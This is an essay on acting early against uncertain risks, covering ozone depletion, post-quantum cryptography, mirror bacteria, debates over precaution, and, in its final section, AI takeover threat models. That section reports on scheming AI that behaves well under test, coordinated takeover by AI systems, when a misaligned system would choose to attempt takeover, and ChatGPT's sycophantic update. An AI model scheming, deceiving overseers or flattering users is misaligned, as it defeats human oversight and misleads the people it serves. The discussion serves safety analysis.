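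Fluorocarbon manufacturers wanted proof that ozone was disappearing, and the American Chemical Society complained that no government had ever regulated a product solely on an unverified prediction. But in 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to act if it could reasonably anticipate a danger to public health, and the agency banned most fluorocarbon sprays in 1978. It still allowed fluorocarbons in refrigerators because there was no cheap and safe substitute. Morone and Woodhouse see the spray ban as a sensible way to gain time, since it removed a large source of the chemicals at low cost while research continued.

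Further restrictions were much harder to achieve. Sweden, Canada, Norway and Denmark also banned the sprays, but most European countries did not. When the agency proposed its limit on total production in 1980, it received about 2,000 formal complaints. The scientific case also seemed to weaken. In 1979 a National Research Council panel predicted that the world would eventually lose about 16.5% of its ozone if emissions continued at the same rate, but by 1983 the council's estimate had fallen to between 2% and 4%. Fluorocarbon sales began to rise again that year.

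In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Computer models had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds, which form in the Antarctic winter and help chlorine destroy ozone very quickly when the sun returns. Molina and Rowland had identified the chemicals responsible, but nobody had foreseen where the worst damage would appear or how fast.

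In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main fluorocarbons by the end of the century. They later strengthened this to a complete phase-out. The Antarctic hole was probably only one reason for the agreement. Two months before the British report, governments had signed a treaty on ozone research, and they had already agreed to meet in 1987 to consider controls. But they had failed for a decade to agree on limits, and they agreed only after the loss had become visible.

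The spray ban was much more anticipatory than the treaty. In 1978 nobody had detected any ozone loss, let alone an injury. By 1987 scientists had measured severe damage to the ozone layer, although they still could not point to anyone it had harmed. Waiting for that evidence prolonged the damage, because fluorocarbons can stay in the air for as long as a century, destroying ozone long after people stop releasing them.

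### Replacing encryption before the machine exists

Computers use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and to check who they are dealing with. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as factoring a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large quantum computer could solve them. Regenscheid (2026) explains in slides for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that such a machine would threaten the most widely used public-key systems but have much less effect on encryption where both sides already share a key.

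No quantum computer is yet large enough, but there are good reasons to start early. Suppose information has to stay secret for *x* years, replacing the old encryption takes *y* years, and the machine arrives in *z* years. The cryptographer Michele Mosca pointed out that some secrets will be exposed if:

x + y > z

For example, a hospital may need to keep its records secret for 20 years and take 10 years to change its systems. A record it sends in year 9 must stay secret until year 29, so a quantum computer that can break the encryption in year 25 would expose the record if somebody had kept a copy. The National Security Agency (NSA) believes that adversaries are keeping such copies, according to a press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Some of the harm may therefore have begun, even though nobody can read the stolen messages yet.

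In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to propose replacements for encryption that future quantum computers could break, and to attack one another's designs. In 2022 two researchers broke one promising candidate in about an hour on an ordinary processor. Cryptographers learned a great deal from the failure, and it did little damage because hardly anyone relied on the design yet. NIST published its first standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on keys (Fluhrer, Dang and colleagues, *ML-KEM Security Considerations*, 2026). That November it issued a draft plan for moving to the new standards.

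ML-KEM relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its designers gave their lattices extra algebraic structure to save computing time. In June 2026, the cr.yp.to blog (2026), which is critical of ML-KEM, quoted the designers' assurance that the best known attacks did not use this structure. Five months later, an AI model at Anthropic found an attack that uses it.

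CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by cryptographers who saw the work two weeks before its release, explains why the standards survived. The attack needs a quantum computer, and its advantage appears only as *n*, the size of each structured part, becomes very large. ML-KEM keeps *n* at 256 and gains security by using more parts. Against its smallest version, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 steps and would be much slower than older attacks that are already hopeless.

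The group nevertheless expected the attack to improve. It recommended continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break the old systems much more easily. It also recommended combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, developing more alternatives, and building systems that let people quickly replace a failed scheme. These are ways to build resilience as well as to anticipate a particular attack.

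In its response of 3 December, NIST (2026) said it was still confident in the new standards and told organisations to speed up the transition, starting with their most critical systems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old encryption. Soghoian complains that the statement named no algorithms and apparently did not address other discoveries that AI companies had privately disclosed to the government.

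Those discoveries concern encryption in use today. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported in a joint statement of 5 December that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of this encryption. The weaknesses do not affect the new standards. The NSA and two other government offices saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the two companies plan to move their systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

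People began this replacement because of quantum computers, but it now also protects them against weaknesses that AI has found. The planners did not need to foresee the second threat, since any serious weakness in the old mathematics is a reason to have an alternative ready. They also had better evidence than most people who act early. Nobody has publicly reported any harm from a quantum attack, but Shor had proved that a large enough quantum computer could break the old mathematics, so the main open question was when someone would build one.

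### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and its DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse all of this. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and a few biologists had hoped to build a whole mirror cell.

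In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Some of the scientists had themselves worked towards creating them. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, as do many of the viruses that keep bacteria in check. Mirror bacteria might escape both, and could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants while spreading with little to stop them. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how the international scientific community took up the warning.

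Mirror bacteria might starve, because most of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. The scientists pointed out, however, that some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, and that ordinary bacteria can grow on them. It remains uncertain whether mirror bacteria would find enough of these nutrients outside a laboratory to compete with ordinary bacteria.

Biologists cannot test how dangerous mirror bacteria would be in the way they tested recombinant DNA. Building even a weakened mirror bacterium would require solving most of the problems in making a dangerous one, and somebody else could copy the method. Biologists can safely study how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, which do not reproduce. But they would still have to infer from these parts how a whole organism would behave, much as Häfele's engineers had to infer the behavior of a whole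 reactor from its parts.

The 38 scientists gave their warning unusually early. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so few people had careers or investments that depended on making one. No harm has occurred so far, and the evidence consists of what biologists know about ordinary bacteria and individual mirror molecules.

In June 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported that some scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. A month later, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) said that mirror life remained strictly hypothetical but that preventing it was proving difficult. Part of the difficulty is deciding which research to stop. Mirror molecules may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but every improvement in making them also brings a mirror cell a little closer.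 Any ban would also need a way to detect violations. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror organisms.

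## How acting early fails, and what it costs

A ban on mirror life would prevent some useful research, and it would achieve nothing if mirror bacteria could never survive outside a laboratory. Wildavsky thought most precautions against imagined dangers gave up benefits for nothing in this way, and his argument deserves serious consideration.

### Wildavsky's case

Wildavsky thought people were very bad at prediction. He told the interviewer Michael Phillips, in *Aaron Wildavsky*, that he had asked many people and read widely but found nobody who had predicted the important developments of his lifetime, such as computers, nuclear warfare and feminism. He overstated this, because physicists had warned governments about atomic bombs before anyone built one. But his view fits AIDS, which nobody predicted. Nobody could therefore have prepared a remedy, and societies had to rely on a biotechnology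 industry that had grown up for other reasons.

If people predict badly, many of the precautions they pay for will guard against harms that never come. Wildavsky argued that money itself makes people safer. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. But healthy people can also earn more, which probably explains part of the link between income and health.

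Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* also quotes Wildavsky's comparison of two earthquakes. The 1971 Los Angeles earthquake killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, killed thousands the following year. Los Angeles was much richer, but California had also required new buildings to resist earthquakes since the 1930s. Most of the Los Angeles victims died in a hospital built before those rules. The comparison is therefore at least as good evidence that anticipation saves lives as that wealth does.

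Caution can also compound until nobody knows how large the danger is. Engineers used to estimate the heaviest load a bridge would carry and multiply it once by a safety margin. Wildavsky complained that regulators now added a margin at every step of a long calculation. If each of ten steps doubles the assumed danger, the result is about 1,000 times the best estimate. Pessimistic assumptions did the Los Alamos physicists no harm, because their calculations showed that the atmosphere would not ignite even on those assumptions. Such assumptions are much less helpful when a calculation does predict disaster, because the margins alone may have produced that result.

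Some precautions create dangers of their own. *Nuclear Power Regulation* (Nichols and Wildavsky, 1987) gives examples from American reactors. To protect pipes from earthquakes, plants fitted them with snubbers, which damp vibration. An inspector complained that the number of snubbers had grown from four to 4,000 or 5,000. Pipes held this tightly suffer more stress whenever a reactor heats up or cools down, which happens far more often than an earthquake. The extra hardware also makes the pipes harder to inspect.

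Regulators also wanted a plant in Vermont to fill its containment building with nitrogen, so that hydrogen could not burn there after an accident. The owner objected that workers would have to carry their own air into a hot, cramped space, so they would inspect the equipment less often. Safety tests can be dangerous too. In 1986, operators at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union switched off several automatic safety systems to test a way to keep emergency power flowing during a blackout. When the reactor went out of control, they had few ways left to stop it.

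Such cases are a good reason to analyse a plant as a whole before adding to it, but a weaker reason to take fewer precautions, because an engineer can often find a precaution that does less harm. The owner of a Tennessee plant, for example, avoided the problems of nitrogen by choosing igniters that would burn off hydrogen before much of it collected.

Wildavsky's last argument was that blocking new things preserves the dangers of old ones. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors stay uncorrected. Electricity is probably the best example. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, cites an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010. That is more than three times the 4,000 or so early deaths from cancer that a United Nations forum expected Chernobyl to cause in total. Wherever fear of reactors kept coal plants running,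 it may well have caused more deaths than it prevented.

### Errors that nobody can correct

This case depends on somebody being left to correct the error. Wildavsky's main evidence was that people had become healthier and safer even as inventors kept introducing new hazards. He concluded that the benefits of taking risks must have outweighed the harm. Short objected that many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, often because governments had begun to monitor public health. The evidence also supports less than Wildavsky claimed, because falling death rates are good evidence about harms that occur every year but almost no evidence about a disaster that has yet to happen and might leave no survivors. Learning after a failure can't lower the risk that the first failure is such a disaster.

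In 1978 Wildavsky and Weiner asked how a society should choose between two errors, but left the question open. A society could do too little and let an avoidable evil overwhelm it, or it could exhaust its resources on evils that never arrive.

In 1979 Wildavsky still made an exception for the most dangerous evils, but in *Searching for Safety* he made one only for dangers that people understand well enough to prevent. He told Phillips that public health measures often meet this standard. He thought the release of genetically engineered organisms did not meet it, and that it was foolish to give up large and likely benefits because of a remote danger.

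Wildavsky also had an answer for people who want extra caution about the worst outcomes. He wrote that a proper risk assessment already multiplies the probability of each outcome by how bad it is, so anyone who then adds "let's be conservative" is counting the badness twice. This is a fair point, but counting it once can be enough to justify great caution. A 1% chance of killing a billion people means ten million expected deaths, which would justify expensive precautions even if nobody knew when or exactly how the disaster would come.

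Resilience is still useful against dangers this large, because some catastrophes would leave survivors who need food, knowledge and working institutions. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, found risk analysis and resilience about equally suitable for unlikely catastrophes. Wildavsky's arguments therefore remain strong for most technologies. They weaken as a larger share of failures becomes unrecoverable, and for a disaster with no survivors, only his warnings about wasteful or harmful precautions still apply.

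### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a government that wants to act early may not know what to do. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

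With cars, for example, a government in 1900 could have steered the new industry towards almost any kind of engine, but it had no reason to prefer one for the sake of cleaner air. In the 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that exhaust fumes were causing the smog over Los Angeles. By then the city had grown up around the car, and millions of people needed one to get to work.

Parson points out that governments have controlled many risks well. Taken literally, the dilemma would make this impossible, because people would never have both the knowledge and the power to act at the same time. He looks separately at what people know about a risk and how easily they can control it, and finds that the dilemma is much milder for some risks than for others.

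| Kind of risk | Effect on the dilemma | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New technology that does harm in a familiar way | Milder, because people can predict the harm | Smoke from a new kind of factory |
| Complex system with precautions built in | Milder, because a few skilled operators run it and accept strict control | Nuclear power, airlines |
| Scientific research that might itself cause a disaster | Milder, because funders can stop or limit it | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders |
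| Newly discovered way of doing harm | Harder, because the products are already in wide use | Fluorocarbons and the ozone layer |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Harder, because nobody can predict behaviour well | Smartphones and driving |
| Loosely defined technology | Harder, because a rule may catch the wrong activities | Artificial intelligence, nanotechnology |

When physicists proposed powerful new particle colliders, a few experts worried that the collisions might start a process that would destroy the earth. Other experts reviewed the danger, the experiments went ahead, and nothing happened. Parson thinks this apparent success may have been good risk management, but that it is also possible the experts knew too little for their review to mean much, and everyone was lucky.

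He put AI in the hardest group because one name covers so many different activities. That is still true of AI as a whole, but only a few companies can train the most powerful models. In this one respect, training those models resembles nuclear power, where regulators had a small number of operators to watch.

For the harder cases, Parson recommends restricting a technology before anyone knows exactly which restrictions it needs, and making the rules easy to tighten or loosen later. He admits that this would shift power from elected politicians to technical experts and break with the usual American presumption that people may develop and use a technology until someone shows a strong reason to stop them.

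Wansley, in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), turns a similar idea into a specific legal proposal. To issue a rule, American agencies must answer public comments, estimate the rule's costs and benefits, and be ready to defend it in court. They seldom have enough facts to do this for a new technology, so they wait. Meanwhile, the industry grows and gains political allies. Wansley argues this happened with fracking, which extracts oil and gas by fracturing rock, and with e-cigarettes.

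He would give agencies two temporary powers. They could run experiments on a risky technology, preferably with random assignment, and they could ban or limit its use elsewhere until the results came in. The ban would protect the public and stop the industry from becoming too powerful to regulate. When the experiments ended, the agency would have to write an ordinary rule or lift the ban. The pause on recombinant DNA research worked much the same way, although scientists imposed it on themselves.

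A temporary ban can do harm too. If e-cigarettes help smokers quit, some people will die because they could not buy them. Wansley also accepts that his method does not suit every danger. Some harms take decades to appear, which is longer than any temporary ban could last. For catastrophic risks, a randomised experiment may be impossible or unethical. An agency could still test parts of a technology that poses such risks during a ban, but it would face Häfele's problem of inferring how the whole behaves from its parts.

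### How common are false alarms?

When real dangers are rare, even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 new technologies would cause a disaster, and that an institution identifies nine of the ten but also raises the alarm over 5% of the 990 harmless ones, or about 50. About 85% of its 59 alarms would be false.

If each precaution works and costs the same, acting on all 59 alarms to catch the nine correct ones is worthwhile as long as a disaster does more than about seven times as much damage as a precaution costs (59 divided by 9). A precaution against a disaster that would kill millions of people could cost a great deal and still pass this test. Wildavsky, however, would have taken nine correct alarms out of 59 as proof that the institution wastes most of its effort.

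The best-known false alarm in public health began in early 1976 at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. A young soldier died of influenza, and tests showed that he and several others had caught a virus normally found in pigs. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 675,000 Americans. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers, so in August Congress made the government responsible for injury claims over the vaccine.

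Vaccination began on 1 October. Within ten weeks more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population, had received the vaccine. Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 cases. About 30 vaccinated people with the syndrome died. The government stopped the programme on 16 December. The virus had never spread widely beyond Fort Dix, where it killed one person.

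Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government, found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. Rough arithmetic suggests that preparing was reasonable at those odds. A repeat of 1918 in the larger population of 1976 would have killed about 1.4 million Americans. If modern medicine had saved 90% of them, 140,000 would still have died, and a vaccine that protected a fifth of the population would have prevented about 28,000 of those deaths. Even at a 2% chance of a pandemic, the vaccine would have saved 560 lives on average, compared with about 30 deaths from its side effect.

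By October a pandemic looked less likely, because winter had passed in the southern hemisphere without an outbreak of the virus. On the same figures, vaccination would save more lives than it took only if the chance of a pandemic was still above about 1 in 1,000, and it may no longer have been. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. The government could have made it, stored it and waited for the virus to reappear. Officials had objected that influenza might spread faster than they could distribute a stored vaccine. That was a serious concern, but they set no point at which they would reconsider.

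In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that earlier writers had called false alarms. They checked whether a government had acted as a precaution in each case and whether later evidence had shown the danger to be unreal. Only four cases met both conditions: the swine flu programme, restrictions on food irradiation, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, and the response to a disease of American maize. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists had not yet settled the question, or no government had acted on the alarm.

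This is good evidence that critics of precaution had padded their lists. But Hansen and Tickner did not start from a list of all precautions, so their result does not show that only 4 in 88 are mistaken. The 88 cases leave out needless rules that nobody complained about and useful products that inventors abandoned because approval would have cost too much. The test was also strict. Scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless, so many needless precautions will remain in the unsettled group indefinitely.

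In the same report, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames opposition to precaution on vested interests and on scientists who demand too much evidence. The report's editors chose most of the other chapters because they were about warnings that governments ignored, so the report cannot show that ignored warnings are more common than false ones, although they may well be.

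### Why governments spend too little on prevention

Governments have political reasons to neglect prevention even when they know it works. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, but not for preparedness. Doubling relief before an election raised the party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2010, only about 3% of federal disaster spending went to preparedness.

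People who receive disaster relief know that they received it, but preparedness mostly helps people who will never find out that a stronger flood wall saved their house. The timing is also bad for politicians, because if a serious flood has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is a 92% chance (0.98^4) that none will come during a four-year term. Voters will therefore usually see the cost of the wall before any benefit.

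Other researchers are less pessimistic about voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), reports that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be true, because people may favour preparedness when they think about it and still not notice which politician funded it. If so, politicians might earn some credit by publicising their preparations.

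The $15 figure is also an average for familiar disasters such as floods and storms, which happen often enough for people to know what works. Nobody can calculate a similar return for a danger without precedent. An official who asks for money to prevent one lacks the strong evidence that supports building flood walls and, as with floods, can expect no reward from voters.

Officials can also lose their jobs for acting early. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control and had urged the swine flu programme, lost his in early 1977. If he had done nothing and no pandemic had come, few people would have known there was a decision to make.

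### Judging success when nothing happens

If a government takes precautions and no disaster follows, the precautions may have worked, the danger may never have existed, or the government may have been lucky. Comparing places that prepared with places that did not only partly helps to tell these explanations apart. In the late 1990s companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the "millennium bug", a flaw in programs that stored only the last two digits of the year. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, even in Italy and Russia, which had spent far less. This suggests that some of the money was wasted. But Italy and Russia had fewer computers to fail and used software that American companies had already repaired, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened if nobody had prepared.

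Covid-19 was a rare chance to check a measure of preparedness against a real disaster. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first, with 83.5 out of 100, Britain second and New Zealand 35th. By the end of 2021 the United States had reported more than 800,000 Covid-19 deaths, while New Zealand, with about a sixty-fifth of the population, had reported about 50.

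Early studies found that the scores did not predict how well countries coped, but reported deaths are a misleading measure of that. Countries with high scores tend to be rich, so they have more old people, who are much more likely to die of Covid-19, and they count their dead more completely. A poor country with a young population could so look successful without having done anything well.

Later researchers adjusted for these differences and still disagreed. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between the scores and either the rate of infection or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues estimated how many more people than usual had died in each country, adjusting for age. Countries with higher scores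 did better on this measure, though the United States did much worse than expected from its score. Several members of Ledesma's team had helped produce the index, which is a reason for some caution, but their measure of deaths was much better than the one in the early studies.

The index probably measured something useful, but it missed much of what mattered. It mostly counted things a country possessed, such as laboratories, plans and laws. It could not measure whether leaders would follow the plans or whether the public would cooperate. The United States received the lowest possible score on the index's question about public confidence in government, but this hardly affected its total.

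An exercise called Crimson Contagion gave a better warning. From January to August 2019, American federal and state officials practised responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge, too little money, and a shortage of protective equipment that American factories could not fix. All of these problems returned in 2020. The exercise had revealed them without anyone falling ill, but the government had only a few months to correct them before the real pandemic began.

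## Whether AI will allow a survivable first failure

AI systems have already failed many times in ways that people could investigate and correct. Bostrom's point that nobody learns from their own extinction applies to AI only if some later failure could be unrecoverable. If so, much depends on whether people learn enough from survivable failures to prevent it.

### The argument that there is only one try

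Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, have made the best-known case that they will not. Yudkowsky set out the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), and the current statement is the book he wrote with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has three steps:

1. At some point, companies will build an AI system that could disempower humanity if it tried.
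2. Until then, they can test their safety methods only on systems that could not. The methods must then work on the dangerous system, although nobody has tried them on one like it.
3. If the methods fail and the system does try, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

The first critical try is the first occasion on which an AI system's misbehaviour could be unrecoverable. Safety methods must work on that occasion without a prior failure of that kind to learn from. These methods mostly concern alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. He wrote that if people could go back four years every time an AI system destroyed everything, they would learn within a century which ideas worked.

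In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they distrust tests on weaker systems. Suppose people are considering making a man called Bob dictator of their country, and they test him first as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so the test is little evidence of what he would do with a real army. Similarly, an AI system that cannot take over has little reason to try, whatever its goals are.

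Developers could try to fool a weaker system into believing it had a chance to take over. But this would test only systems that are easy to fool, and a fake opportunity may differ from a real one in ways that affect how the system behaves. Researchers could instead study how a system works inside and predict what it would do with more power. That prediction would depend on a theory of how AI systems change as they become more capable, and nobody could have tested the theory on a system able to take over.

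Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a theory to Newton's laws of motion, which passed an enormous number of tests with only small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. Yet a spacecraft navigating by those laws at close to the speed of light would go off course. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) used the same example to argue that people should ask as little as possible of the first dangerous system, since Newton's laws are good enough to put a satellite into orbit.

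The comparison shows that a method can pass every available test and then fail in new conditions, but not how often this happens. A Lawfare review of the book listed three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

### Four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage

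The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the argument while working at the funder Open Philanthropy. He links the first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which an AI system, or several together, could disempower humanity if they tried. Until AI systems have this advantage, people are safe because the systems cannot take over, but afterwards people have to rely on them not choosing to. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

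| Kind of advantage | How people would lose control | How they might avoid this |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system takes over by itself | Keep power spread out and defences strong, so that no single system could succeed |
| Coordination | Several systems agree to take over together | Rely less on AI to guard against AI, and stop systems from communicating secretly |
| Short-term correlation | Many systems seek power at about the same time, without any agreement | Very hard, since blocking communication is not enough |
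| Long-term correlation | Many systems seek power over a longer period, without any agreement | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of preventing a unilateral advantage and should try to. But the best defence against a very capable AI hacker may be another very capable AI system. The more people rely on AI systems to guard against one another, the more power those systems hold collectively, and the more harm they could do by cooperating. This does not make a takeover inevitable, because the systems may have no way to coordinate, and simpler tools that people can check may do some of the guarding.

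AI systems that never communicate could still act at the same time. A war or a major cyberattack might make it easier for many of them to seize power at once, or one system's attempt might prompt others to join in. If the attempts came months apart, people would have more time to deal with each.

Carlsmith points out that a critical try is not alarming in itself. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water would not live to learn from the mistake if the water were poisoned, but the risk is tiny. People have also succeeded at very difficult things on the first try, such as landing on the Moon. Two months before the first landing in 1969, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about ten miles of the surface. They rehearsed almost everything except the final descent, under conditions similar enough to the real landing for the practice to be useful.

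The dispute therefore depends on how similar weaker AI systems are to stronger ones. One reason to expect a difference is scheming, in which a system pretends to be aligned so that it can gain power later. Such a system would deliberately behave well in a rehearsal, whereas the Moon was the same in the rehearsal and the landing. Carlsmith adds that developers might never have to solve this problem, because ordinary training may not produce schemers. People would then have been safe all along, though they might not have been able to show it beforehand.

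### Whether gradual progress gives people many tries

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that the book draws far too sharp a line between weak and dangerous systems. He writes that AI has improved quickly but continuously, and that different skills reach human level at different times. People also become more capable as they use AI, including at defending themselves and at studying AI systems.

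Barak's version of the story has many Bobs. One starts as an intern, a later one manages a team, and an even later one may become the real mayor of a town. A takeover would be a surprise only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks this is very unlikely and expects a series of growing failures instead. He accepts that people might explain these failures away and end in disaster, but says they would then have "had many shots and missed them all."

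Other critics say that a system able to take over would be the last try rather than the first, because companies will already have built and corrected many general AI systems, probably with a great deal of help from AI. This is a fair criticism of the name, which can suggest that developers would start with no experience. But it doesn't refute the second step of the argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people can learn from weaker systems. They doubt that those lessons will hold for a system with a real opportunity to take over, and even gradual progress has to pass the point where a system gets that opportunity.

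In the online discussion of Barak's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described how gradual progress could still mislead people. Suppose that systems above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide their scheming, but can take over only above a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study only the schemers below X, while their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they caught might also be a poor guide to the others, because they were the ones that got caught. Barak replied that researchers could still learn something useful, even if only that the problem was getting worse.

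One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming was more pessimistic, predicting that the rate of observed misbehaviour will fall towards zero as systems get better at recognising tests and companies train them not to do whatever the tests catch. This would look like progress whether or not the underlying problem had gone away.

Another reader suggested a simple model. Suppose a system's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try once it believes the chance has reached 23%. Nothing looks wrong for 22 days. If its developers can make it overestimate its chance by five points, it will try on day 18, when the real chance is 18%. They will then probably stop it and have a genuine attempt to study.

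Even without the trick, an attempt with a 23% chance of success would fail 77% of the time. A system that waited until its chance was 95% would leave people only a 5% chance of surviving to learn from the attempt. The odds of a survivable failure therefore depend heavily on how long the system is willing to wait. It might try early if it expected its developers to retrain it or a rival system to take over first. With many systems from several companies, some would probably misjudge their chances and get caught, as Barak points out. But a system that did not mind whether it or its successor took over could wait. No one yet knows how a real system would decide when to act.

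Surviving the first critical try would not end the danger, because companies would keep building more capable systems. If each of ten generations had a 5% chance of an unrecoverable failure, the total risk would be about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). If people learned enough from each success to halve the next generation's risk, the total would be only about 10%. About half of that would come from the first generation, before there was any success to learn from.

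### Releasing AI in steps

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment rests on the belief that progress will be gradual. The company releases a system while its abilities are still limited, watches how people use and misuse it, and corrects what goes wrong. In a 2025 statement on safety, it said it no longer expected AI to change everything in one sudden moment, and that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. Gradual releases also give schools, businesses and governments time to adjust.

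The policy worked fairly well in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas, a fault called sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, although a few expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. Users noticed almost immediately, and the company began withdrawing the update within four days. Real use had exposed a fault that the tests missed, and society as a whole could easily bear the error.

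But AI companies often correct a fault without understanding it, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, another supplement to their book. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers, by contrast, usually retrain a misbehaving system until the behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares note that sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, after months of attempts to fix it.

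A remedy can work before anyone understands why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before scientists discovered how it relieves pain. But people who do not know why a remedy works cannot easily predict when it will stop working, and a remedy that worked on earlier AI systems may fail on a new one. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that failures would grow steadily enough to give clear warning, since a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

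Also, iterative deployment lets people learn only about the systems that companies release. A company could use its most capable system internally for months, for example to design the next one, while the public used a much weaker one. In the discussion of his post, Barak agreed that a future with no competition and only internal use would be risky.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI systems will gain that much power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. They also distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it. A business would not trust an AI system with important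 decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience over keeping advanced AI in a few hands, which they think would create single points of failure. Much of this resilience consists of protections put in place beforehand that help whatever the source of the harm, such as more secure software and better epidemic monitoring. They consider takeover by a misaligned system too speculative a danger to justify drastic restrictions.

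Narayanan and Kapoor's historical point is strong for hospitals, schools and factories, where people have to change how they work before AI can do much. It is weaker for AI companies, which use their own systems to write code and run experiments. A system would not need the rest of the economy to adopt it to gain influence over its successors. Their rule that a system must first prove itself in minor tasks resembles Bob's trial as mock dictator. The rule should catch an incompetent system but may miss one that behaves well until it has more power.

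Resilience is still valuable if they are wrong about the speed of change. More secure computers and better protection against disease would make it harder for any single system to take over, which is also how Carlsmith hopes to prevent a unilateral advantage. In the model of the first failure, these measures would lower the share of unrecoverable failures, but they could not help people correct a takeover that had already succeeded.

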